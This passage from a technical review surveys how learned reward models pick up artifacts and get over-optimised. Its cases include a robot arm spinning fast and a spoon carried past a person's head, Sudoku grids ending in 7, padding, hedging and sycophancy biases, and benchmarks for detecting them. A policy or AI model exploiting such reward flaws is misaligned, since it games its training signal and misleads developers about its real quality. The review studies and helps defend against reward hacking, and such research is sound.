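The outcome also depends on which other answers the policy can give. If all four combinations of quality and artifact are available and equally likely at first, the answer that has both gets a score of 1 and, at a temperature of 0.1, 98% of the probability. The policy then gives good answers despite the flawed reward. The artifact causes harm when the policy can produce it more easily in bad answers than in good ones.

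A small weight on the artifact isn't necessarily safe. If the reward weights quality at 0.6 and the artifact at 0.4, an answer with a quality of 1 and an artifact value of 0 scores 0.6. It beats any answer with no quality as long as the artifact stays between 0 and 1. But a policy can often push an artifact such as speed or length far beyond its range in the training data. An answer with no quality and an artifact value of 2 would score 0.8 and beat the good answer.

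*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) splits the learned reward in the same way, as $\alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ is the probability that an answer is acceptable and $s$ is a spurious feature. Gans shows that the spurious part multiplies the policy's probabilities by a factor that grows as the temperature falls. In the example above, $\alpha$ is 0.4. At a temperature of 0.1, quality multiplies the good answer's probability by $e^4$, or about 55, while the artifact multiplies the bad answer's by $e^6$, or about 403.

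### Why training can help before it does harm

Gans also gives an example with three answers, where $\alpha$ is 0.6. Under the base model, a good answer and a mediocre one each have a probability of 49%, and a bad one has 2%. The good answer has a 0.9 chance of being acceptable, the mediocre one 0.6, and the bad one 0.4. The bad answer still gets the highest learned reward, 0.64, because it is full of the spurious feature. The good answer gets 0.62 and the mediocre one 0.48.

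Gans points out that average acceptability falls from 0.743 to 0.4 if optimisation is strong enough. His numbers also imply that it rises first:

| Temperature | Share of good answer | Share of bad answer | Average learned reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.04 | 91% | 6% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
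| 0.005 | 31% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |

At first, training mostly replaces the mediocre answer with the good one, because the good one's reward is 0.14 higher. The bad answer's reward is only 0.02 higher than the good one's, which makes little difference until the temperature falls to about 0.02. A developer who checked the policy at a temperature of 0.04 would see a clear improvement and might decide to train harder. They could not detect the problem from the learned reward, because it keeps rising.

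An accuracy test on the base model's answers also does little to reveal the problem, because the bad answer makes up only 2% of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of the method, argues that a reward model has to be reliable in the parts of the output space that optimisation will move the policy towards, not just on existing labels. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a robotics case in which the evaluation of a visual reward model masked its errors on the subset of behaviour that optimisation amplified.

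### Three simulated robot tasks

Tien and colleagues trained policies on accurate learned rewards in three simulated robot tasks: bringing the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

Each task has a known true reward, which the researchers used to label pairs of recorded movements. The recordings came from an expert policy that took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time. The researchers fitted a neural network to 52,326 comparisons and trained a policy on the network's output for a million steps, repeating the process three times. The network's input contained everything needed to work out the true reward.

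| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

These poor results came from the learned reward itself, not from a failure of reinforcement learning to optimise it. Tien and colleagues tested this by scoring both policies with the learned reward. In reaching, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 45.0, while the much better policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4. The learned reward also gave the worse policy the higher score in the other two tasks.

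In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast, even though the learned reward correctly ranked a recording of a folded arm below one of a successful reach. Speed correlated weakly with reward in the recordings, so the network learned a small positive weight on speed. The trained policy spun the arm faster than any arm in the recordings, and at those speeds the speed term outweighed everything else in the reward. The itch-scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles because its reward gave too much weight to the movement of two joints.

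The high accuracy is less impressive than it looks because many test pairs compare a nearly expert movement with a nearly random one, and almost any feature that improves with skill ranks such pairs correctly. Training a policy requires finer distinctions between movements that all score well, some of which are unlike anything in the recordings.

### What made the learned rewards better or worse

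More data helped a lot in feeding but very little in the other two tasks:

| Comparisons | Success in reaching | Success in feeding | Success in itch scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 4.0% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| 7,140 | 5.3% | 43.7% | 0.3% |
| 52,326 | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |

Tien and colleagues made the largest dataset by pairing up just 324 recorded movements, so the number of comparisons grew much faster than the variety of behaviour. The same failure occurred at every dataset size in a fourth task, landing a spacecraft. In a fifth task, which rewards a simulated animal mostly for running forward, the learned reward clearly preferred the worse policy only with the smallest dataset. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on a single feature that the network received directly.

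*Distractor features* are inputs that do not affect the true reward. In the reaching task, they include the angles and speeds of the joints. The policy's performance improved almost linearly as the researchers removed these features, and it was much better once all were gone. Removing them also raised test accuracy slightly, so the data had contained some evidence that they were irrelevant, but not enough for the network to ignore them.

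*Label noise* greatly affected the policy but hardly changed test accuracy. Tien and colleagues simulated four kinds of rater. One chose with the randomness that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, one gave less weight to the early part of a movement, one skipped pairs in which both movements were poor, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Policies did much worse with all four. The Bradley-Terry rater mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs, and the reward learned from its labels was at least as accurate on test pairs as one learned from perfect labels.

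To see where the damage occurred, the researchers measured how far each learned reward was from the true one using EPIC, a distance that ignores rescaling and potential shaping. In the feeding task, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from noise-free labels on the training recordings (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states that policies visited during reinforcement learning (0.164 against 0.130). The theorem showing that Bradley-Terry mistakes are informative assumes unlimited comparisons of every possible behaviour, and in these experiments extra noisy comparisons sometimes made the policy worse.

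Partial observability did the most harm in the feeding task. When the reward model received no information about the food, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled what was on it. A policy with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the failure came from the reward model's lack of information about the food.

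*Model size* had no consistent effect. With the largest dataset, performance on the feeding task improved steadily as the reward network grew, which may be why the reward with full information reached 97.3% in this test but 60.3% in the main one. On the reaching task, performance rose at first and then fell below that of the smallest network. Larger networks also did worse with the smallest dataset. In one comparison, a larger network was closer to the true reward on the training states (0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the states reached in reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598).

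None of these changes was enough for itch scratching. A scratch requires contact at a point some distance from the previous contact, without too much force. The network had all the measurements it needed to detect a scratch, but it didn't learn to combine them. Performance improved drastically once the researchers added one feature indicating whether a scratch had occurred. This supports the case for teaching a robot features separately, as Bobu and colleagues do, at least when the person can name the feature.

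### Why removing distractors did not help in feeding

The main error in the feeding reward involved a relevant feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Let $d$ be how far the spoon is in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The true reward included the term $-|d|$, which is highest at the mouth. The learned reward had a term closer to $-d$.

In front of the face the two terms are identical, and nearly all the recorded movements approached from there. They come apart once the spoon passes the mouth:

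| Position of the spoon | $d$ | True term $-\lvert d\rvert$ | Learned term $-d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front | 20 | −20 | −20 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | −20 | 20 |

The robot therefore earned more by moving the spoon past the person's head than by feeding them. Deleting the distractors did not fix this error, because the spoon's position had to stay in the input. The policy may also have done well before the deletion, leaving little room for improvement. The distribution shift that Tien and colleagues report for feeding with distractors is identical to that of the reward that reached 97.3%.

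Asking people which features matter, as Peng and colleagues do, would not reveal this type of error either, because someone asked about feeding would rightly say that the spoon's position matters. Correcting the reward requires a comparison that includes a spoon behind the head, or a reward model restricted to functions of distance.

### The glass of water

The failures in Tien and colleagues' tasks came from patterns that happened to be in the recordings. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* deliberately built artifacts into Confusing Minigrid, a benchmark of six grid-world tasks. In three of them, an agent must carry a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water indicates success, but the agent could calm the water by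 stopping anywhere.

The other three tasks use position or colour. For example, the goal is usually in one place, or the key the agent has to fetch is usually yellow. The misleading pattern occurs 90% of the time in training, and in testing the goal's position or the key's colour can vary.

The researchers limited low-scoring runs to 10% of the recordings, reasoning that real datasets contain few costly failures. This makes the artifact harder to expose, because a run in which the agent stops in the wrong place would show that calm water doesn't always mean the agent has reached the goal.

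Their method, IMPEC, tries to get more out of each question by ranking runs instead of comparing isolated pairs:

1. It fits a reward network that keeps a range of plausible weights instead of a single set.
2. It selects the run whose rank would reduce the uncertainty about those weights the most.
3. It asks the person to compare this run with a few others until its place in the ranking is clear.
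4. It derives the remaining comparisons. If the new run beats one run, it also beats every run ranked lower.

If the person makes no mistakes, about five questions are enough to place a new run in a ranking of 30, and the placement yields 30 comparisons. A wrong answer can make several of those comparisons wrong. The researchers acknowledge that noisy preferences could be a problem, and they kept the noise low in their experiments.

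IMPEC and an ordinary reward model each had 300 questions, or 600 in two harder tasks. The table gives the average true return over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Task | Ordinary comparisons | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, empty room | 12.9 (8.2) | 18.1 (2.2) | 0.10 |
| Water, moving obstacles | 7.2 (6.6) | 11.8 (2.8) | 0.09 |
| Water, lava | 8.7 (12.8) | 17.7 (2.0) | 0.08 |
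| Lava, goal usually in one place | 3.5 (1.3) | 7.2 (2.2) | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key, usually yellow | 10.6 (2.9) | 11.5 (1.2) | 0.26 |
| Go to a door, usually in the upper wall | 1.6 (0.3) | 1.7 (0.5) | 0.37 |

The standard deviations in the water tasks are large because some runs of the ordinary method learned the goal and did well, while others learned the artifact and failed. The average therefore describes neither group. When the feedback fits two explanations, chance differences in training can determine which one the model learns.

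The evidence for IMPEC itself is modest. In a larger test with 25 runs per method, it failed twice and the ordinary method failed six times (p = 0.082). Choosing informative pairs without ranking them also led to six failures. The ordinary method needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as IMPEC. The paper describes this as ten times the data, but IMPEC used 300 questions in total, including those for ranking, so the ordinary method used five times as many questions.

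### Looking for the artifact inside the reward

A developer who could see what a reward depends on might catch an artifact before training a policy. Michaud and colleagues looked for these dependencies with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. One version computes how much the reward changes with each pixel, and another blurs a patch of the image and records the effect on the reward. The researchers then tested their guesses by giving the reward model hand-edited images.

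In a small grid world, an agent earns 1 for moving onto a goal block, which it then covers. The saliency map showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the image after the move, although the true reward depends on where the goal was before the move and where the agent is after it. Michaud and colleagues suspected that the learned reward was high whenever no goal block was visible. When they removed the block from an image, the model gave a reward close to 1, although the agent hadn't reached a goal. When they used two blocks and the agent covered one, leaving the other visible, the reward was close to 0.

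In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward relied mainly on an artifact, the score display. The displayed score changes at the moment the player earns a point, so the network could predict the reward without learning anything about the game. In Breakout, the display changes one step late, so the network tracked the ball instead.

These maps can reveal an artifact, but they don't show how much damage it will do. In the grid world mentioned earlier, which has a second goal, a badly wrong reward still produced a good policy because covering one goal, which left only one visible, scored higher than leaving both visible. Michaud and colleagues point out that the same reward would fail completely if the world contained an object that destroyed all the goals, because the agent would go to that object instead.

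Seaquest was similar. Removing the score display, the learned reward's main input, made that reward much noisier, but a policy trained on it still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for a policy trained on the true reward. With the display, the two policies earned 712 and 1,746 points, so relative to the policy trained on the true reward, the policy trained on the learned reward did no worse without the display.

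Part of the problem is that a saliency map shows how strongly the reward responds to a feature but not how far a policy can push that feature. Tien and colleagues therefore recorded how much each feature varied in the trained policy's behaviour. The reaching reward responded only weakly to joint speed, but the policy varied speed enormously. This explained the spinning, but they could measure the variation only after training the policy.

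### Over-optimisation curves

In language models, researchers usually study the same process by measuring how real performance changes as a policy is optimised further against a reward model. The standard reference is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human labels are expensive, Gao et al. replaced the human labeller with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxy and measured the gold score.

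They used two methods of optimisation. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, while best-of-$n$ sampling leaves it alone, generates $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. With both, the gold score first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the base policy, these curves fit the results well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

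Here $\alpha$ determines the initial gain and $\beta$ the later decline. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed its prediction up to $n = 60{,}000$.

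Larger reward models and more data raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise more. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, by contrast, only the larger networks learned to block the slip road. Gao and colleagues compared just two policy sizes, so their results don't show that capable policies are generally safe.

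Penalising divergence did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. The penalty acted like stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise concludes that weaker optimisation does not fix an unreliable reward, and that reshaping a reward does not protect it from excessively strong optimisation.

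The best-of-$n$ curve is also relevant to Gans's advice to keep a broadly capable base model and select among its answers afterwards. This makes it easy to replace a reward model that turns out to be wrong. But until someone does, selecting the highest-scoring of many answers also favours answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Random error alone doesn't easily explain why the curves fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. Gao and colleagues show that if both are normally distributed, a fixed share of any gain in the proxy is real:

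$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the variances are equal, half of the gain is real and half is noise. The gold score then rises more slowly than the proxy, but it never falls. Since the measured scores did fall, the errors must have had some other form. An artifact that conflicts with quality among the highest-scoring answers would cause such a fall, as in Gans's example. But the curves don't show which errors were responsible.

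*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same reinforcement-learning formula also fits the results of methods such as direct preference optimisation, which use no separate reward model. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

The question of how much data justifies how much optimisation remained open until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed an answer. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the allowed divergence, the gain is roughly proportional to

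$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The formula comes from treating optimisation as choosing the best of many random draws. The best of $M$ draws from a bell curve lies about $\sqrt{2 \log M}$ standard deviations above the average, so each further gain requires many more draws. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation.

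It implies that the divergence budget should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data, and that the returns from more data diminish steeply. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by about 25%. Doubling the gain would require raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power.

Aouad and colleagues' theory is less informative about artifacts because it assumes that each answer's reward is independent, so no feature can cause the model to misjudge a whole class of answers. The theory also sets an upper limit on the gain but doesn't imply that the gain falls once the policy exceeds its budget. An artifact can lead to a worse result than this limit suggests, because more comparisons of the same kind may never reveal it.

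### Feedback on the policy's own behaviour

The obvious repair is to show people what the trained policy does and add their judgements to the data. In the example of quality and artifact, this should work quickly. The policy produces the answer that has only the artifact, and someone compares it with the answer that has only quality. This gives the reward model its first pair in which the two features conflict. Moving slightly more than 0.1 of weight from the artifact to quality is enough to reverse the ranking. As with accuracy and length, this change doesn't worsen the fit to the old comparisons.

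Tien and colleagues found that updating the reward model with comparisons of the policy's own movements didn't work in their robot tasks. In each round, they took ten movements from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the original recordings, and continued training both the reward model and the policy on the enlarged dataset. After 50 rounds, the reward model still predicted preferences very accurately, but the policy still performed poorly.

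They call this test preliminary, and it doesn't show the cause. A neural network can learn that one way of spinning is bad without learning that speed is irrelevant, so the policy may switch to another way that still scores well. Ten new movements per round may also have been too few to change a network that had already learned from many others.

Results for language models are more encouraging. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated rounds of feedback and training on AlpacaFarm, a controlled benchmark. Over-optimisation tended to decrease with each round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but performance gains also shrank.

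Restarting the policy from the base model at each new round was robust but limited how far optimisation could go. Policies started in other ways often failed to recover from over-optimisation in an early round. This may partly explain Tien and colleagues' result, because they kept training the same policy instead of starting again.

Even when fresh feedback works, it arrives after the policy has changed. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept producing apologies, which earned inflated rewards, until training collapsed. The paper proposes adapting the reward model throughout training, using the policy's hidden states (the internal activations of its network).

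In the paper's small illustration, with eight over-optimised answers and eight normal ones, hidden states were useful for detecting over-optimisation. But unusual hidden states show only that the policy has changed, not whether people would like the result. A policy that has found a better kind of answer will also have them.

Tien and colleagues also tried to keep the policy near the training data without any new labels. They trained a second network to detect states unlike those in the recordings and subtracted a penalty for such states from the reward. Performance got worse. Like the reward model, the second network stayed fixed while the policy trained, and the policy found states that the network misclassified as familiar.

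Feedback on new behaviour also can't add an input that the reward model lacks. If the feeding model has no information about the food, it may have to give the same score to a careful movement and one that spills everything, however many times a person compares them.

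## Artifacts found in reward models for language models

A chatbot's reward model receives the whole question and answer, so any property of the text can affect the score, including many that nobody thought to list. A robot's reward model, by contrast, can fail because it lacks an input, as when Tien and colleagues' feeding model had no information about the food.

Developers usually build such a model from an existing language model. They collect prompts with two or more answers each, and a person, a program or another language model marks the better answer. They then replace the part of the network that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs a single number. The network turns a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a long list of internal activations $h(x, y)$, and the new layer typically computes

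$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y)$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$, and usually the rest of the network too, to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss. Like the robot's reward, the formula is a weighted sum of features, but nobody chose or named these features. Llama-3.1-8B, the basis of several public reward models, has 4,096 of them. No single feature is simply the length of the answer, so researchers have to change the text and measure the effect on the score to find out how much length matters.

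### Three routes to an undeserved high score

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) is an early account of how artifacts get into rewards for text. It describes three routes and demonstrates each with small networks.

**Label noise.** The task is to complete a Sudoku grid written as a row of digits, and the reward is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished grid is valid. Pang and colleagues trained the classifier on a million grids, half of them labelled valid. They mislabelled 500 invalid grids as valid and made these the only grids that ended in 7, so a final 7 perfectly predicted the label "valid".

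The classifier reached 99.3% accuracy on held-out grids, which came from the same source and had the same kind of wrong labels. When the researchers gave it 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7, it classified every one as valid. They then trained a generator by reinforcement learning, using the classifier to supply the reward. About 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7 and the average reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. When a generator was instead trained to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, 74.7% of its grids were valid. Imitation reproduces a rare mistake about as often as it occurs in the data, whereas reinforcement learning makes the mistake more common because it earns a high reward.

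**Natural correlation.** An artifact can also come from correct labels. Pang and colleagues used a dataset in which experts had marked the errors in English translations of Chinese sentences. They trained a classifier to predict whether each word was free of errors and used its output as the reward for that word. The experts had found no error in 98.3% of the ellipses ("..."), presumably because translators mostly put them where they belonged. The classifier learned to score an ellipsis close to 1 wherever it appeared. A translation system can then gain about half a point by writing an ellipsis in place of a word that would score 0.5.

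After training, more than three quarters of the translations contained ellipses. Their BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for a system trained by imitation. Other runs produced other artifacts. One generator overused the word "conduct", writing that "countries and regions have been able to conduct the evidence". The experts had marked that word as correct about 95% of the time. The labels were right, so rechecking them would not have helped.

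**Covariate shift.** This is another name for distribution shift. Pang and colleagues trained a summariser using rewards from a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to a set of articles. The shortest summary in the classifier's data had seven tokens, but after training, over 90% of the summariser's outputs had at most two tokens. A nearly empty summary contains hardly any claims that could be false, so judging it faithful was not exactly wrong, but nothing in the classifier's data indicated that such a summary was useless.

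Pang and colleagues planted the Sudoku errors and say they wanted only to show that such failures exist. To learn how often they occur, researchers have to test reward models that people use.

### Rewriting an answer to change one feature

Longer answers may also contain more information, so comparing scores with length across ordinary answers doesn't isolate the effect of length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared rewritten versions of the same answer. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to strengthen one feature, and then rewrote the result to weaken that feature again. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, since rewriting can leave traces of its own.

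They did this for 100 questions per feature and scored the pairs with four public reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

| Feature | Instruction for strengthening it | Reward models favoured it | People favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Make the answer longer and change nothing else | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Structure | Make the answer more structured | 89.5% | About the same |
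| Jargon | Use specialised terms | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Agreement | Validate the user's view and mirror their language | Somewhat less than people | About 50% |
| Vagueness | Mention more aspects in less detail | About 61% | Roughly 10–20% |

The last figure for people is an estimate. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an average gap of 20.5 percentage points between reward models and people across the five features. Subtracting the gaps for length and jargon leaves about 50 points for agreement and vagueness together, and they describe the rates for agreement as similar.

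The jargon result fits the idea of an artifact well. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data and found that when only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. In ordinary answers, jargon often accompanies expertise. When the rewriting separated the two, people preferred the answer with jargon only 20.9% of the time, while the reward models preferred it 47.5% of the time, close to the rate in the training data. The models did not favour jargon outright, but they did not penalise it as people did.

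The rate for structure was 89.5%, but people liked the structured answers just as much, so the high rate alone does not show a bias. This result is in some doubt because the paper's printed instruction for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing agreement. If the researchers used it as printed, the supposedly plain answers may have kept their lists.

The human judgements were noisy. The paper's agreement figures imply that all three people made the same choice on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the agreement pairs, while three coin tosses match 25% of the time. This makes it hard to interpret the paper's finding that reward models and the human majority disagreed on 39.4% of pairs. The overall rates are more reliable. People favoured the longer answer in about 30 of 89 pairs, clearly less than half.

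The vagueness results need more caution, because a rewrite that covers more topics in less depth changes the content as well as the style. Three of the researchers also judged those pairs themselves, reasoning that the questions required expertise.

### Length and hedging in newer reward models

Several early studies found that reward models favoured long answers, and developers responded by removing this pattern from their training data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether that had worked by comparing five public reward models: four recent ones and an older one built on the DeBERTa language model.

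They generated a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem in a set of school maths problems, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively, then had a language model pad the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model unaffected by length should choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often with and without the padding.

The DeBERTa model did little better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, but it usually chose the correct solution when that solution was padded, because it rewarded the padding. Several newer models had the opposite bias, so padding a correct solution made them more likely to choose the incorrect one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to data curation meant to remove the bias toward length.

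This is compatible with Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that reward models favoured longer answers. They tested an earlier generation of models on general questions, and a model may treat length differently in maths. On a general benchmark with varied answers, one of the newest models still scored longer answers somewhat higher (a rank correlation of 0.27, against 0.61 for DeBERTa). Part of such a correlation is legitimate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that scores rise with length when the extra words carry information, and people may also simply like longer answers.

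Fein and colleagues also tested hedging by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. When they added it to correct answers, the models' accuracy at choosing them over incorrect ones fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were incorrect, all five models favoured the one without the hedge, although a wrong answer that admits doubt is less misleading. Training a chatbot on these scores would tend to make it sound certain whether or not it is right.

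### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied its milder form, in which an answer validates an opinion. Fein and colleagues studied questions that have a correct answer, so they did not need a human comparison. They selected questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. The model should still score the correct answer highest, whether the suggestion is right or wrong.

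| Reward model | Favours the user's wrong answer | Favours the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

DeBERTa favored the answer that agreed with the user about as often when the user was wrong as when the user was right. AllenAI-Llama-8B gave more weight to correctness, but a wrong suggestion from the user still reversed its ranking more than half the time on questions it had originally ranked correctly. Even the best model in the table made this mistake on almost a quarter of such questions.

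*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested whether reward models favor answers that agree with a misconception in the prompt. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the misconception and 64 that corrected it, then compared the average scores of the two groups. Averages are more informative than a single pair of answers, which might also differ in clarity or length. Agreement scored higher than correction on a significant share of the prompts, and the pattern was similar across benchmarks and types of reward model.

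A reward model can learn to favor sycophancy even when the raters' instructions discourage it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model made of named criteria whose weights researchers can read directly. This reward model was fitted to the preferences of Gemma, a Google language model, which judged answers by the written principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Those principles explicitly discourage sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. The answers Gemma preferred were apparently more sycophantic, on average, than the ones it rejected.

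Sycophancy is also hard to separate from other features. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites Beigi and colleagues (2026), who found that answers exploiting a reward model's bias toward length and answers exploiting its bias toward agreement produced nearly the same internal activations. When they optimised a policy to exploit only one of these biases, it also came to exploit the other more.

### What the benchmarks test

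Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with answers of known quality, help developers choose between reward models. RewardBench, the first to become widely used, tests whether a reward model scores a good answer higher than a bad one. *RM-Bench* (2024) focuses on subtle errors and style.

A more demanding successor is *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which for most of its 1,865 prompts offers one good answer and three bad ones, so that guessing yields 25%. It covers six areas:

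- Factuality, where some of the bad answers come from language models under instructions to make subtle mistakes.
- Precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.
- Maths.
- Safety, meaning whether an answer rightly complies with a request or refuses it.
- Focus, where the bad answers stray from the question.
- Ties, where several answers are equally good.

The ties come closest to a direct test for artifacts. "Red" and "green" are equally good answers when a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, so a large difference between their scores must come from something irrelevant. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 1.0 and the wrong answer "brown" 0.5. It ranks both correct answers above the wrong one, but a policy would gain 2.0 in reward by switching from "green" to "red" and only 0.5 by switching from "brown" to "green". Malik and colleagues therefore also check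 whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

The best reward model in their published results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averages 84.1, scoring 98.4 on focus but only 66.3 on precise instructions. Fein and colleagues still listed it as the leader in 2026, with the top five models about five points apart. In the table on sycophancy, where it appears as Skywork-Llama-8B, it favoured the user's wrong answer 30.8% of the time. Skywork-Qwen-8B scores lower on the benchmark, at 78.4, but made that mistake less often. AllenAI-Llama-8B scores 72.8 and made it almost twice as often as Skywork-Llama-8B.

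The mismatch makes sense because no area of the benchmark tests the effect of adding only a user's opinion, a hedge or padding to an answer. When Fein and colleagues weakened the biases towards length, hedging and answer position by editing the models' internal activations, the average RewardBench 2 score fell only from 70.1 to 69.3, so the score is a poor measure of how large these biases are.

### Whether a better score means a better chatbot

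Evidence is mixed on whether benchmark scores predict the quality of trained policies, partly because researchers have tested different uses of the reward model. *RM-Bench* reports that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark picked better solutions to coding and maths problems in best-of-$n$ sampling. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with best-of-$n$ results.

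*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues call their newer benchmark a helpful signal for reinforcement learning but warn against simply taking the model with the highest score. In their experiments, performance could drop significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different families of language model.

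Best-of-$n$ sampling chooses among answers that the base model already gives, and a benchmark contains similar answers. Reinforcement learning can move the policy beyond them, as in Tien and colleagues' robot tasks, so accuracy on a fixed set of answers is not enough to judge a reward model.

Fein and colleagues suggest that a stylistic artifact could explain part of the benefit of matching families, though they did not train policies to test this. They measured how typical each answer was of a particular language model's writing by comparing the probability that this model assigned to the text with the probabilities from other models. They then correlated this measure with the reward. The average strength of the correlation was about 0.1, but for individual language models it ranged from 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. Each reward model therefore rewards some models' styles and penalises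 others.

### Reading a preference dataset before training on it

Tests that rewrite answers can only find artifacts that someone has thought of. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) search the preference data for unexpected ones. They applied their method to Dolci, an open dataset used to train the Olmo 3 language models.

The method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's activations as a combination of a few active features out of a very large set. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a refusal or a religious text. The search goes as follows:

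1. Run the autoencoder on both answers in every comparison and record which features are active in each.
2. Group features that tend to occur together, because a single concept is often split among several.
3. For each comparison $i$ and group of features $m$, compute $u_{i,m}$, which is positive if the group is more active in the preferred answer and negative if it is more active in the rejected one.
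4. For each type of prompt $k$, compare the average inside that type with the average everywhere else:

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \text{average of } u_{i,m} \text{ inside } k \; - \; \text{average of } u_{i,m} \text{ outside } k$$

Suppose praise for the user has an average $u$ of 0.30 in comparisons about physics and 0.05 elsewhere. The difference of 0.25 suggests the data reward flattery specifically when people ask about physics. The subtraction also removes patterns that run through the whole dataset. For example, preferred answers may activate more features of every kind because they are generally longer.

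A second version of the search starts from a concept in the answers, such as refusal, and looks for the parts of the dataset that reward or penalise it. In both versions, another language model describes each group, and the researchers read examples to check the description.

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and compared its answers before and after training. The version that starts from concepts in the answers predicted the changes very well ($R^2 = 0.9$, where 1 is perfect), and better than the version that starts from types of prompt ($R^2 = 0.58$). Many of the patterns the prompt-based version finds occur in only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

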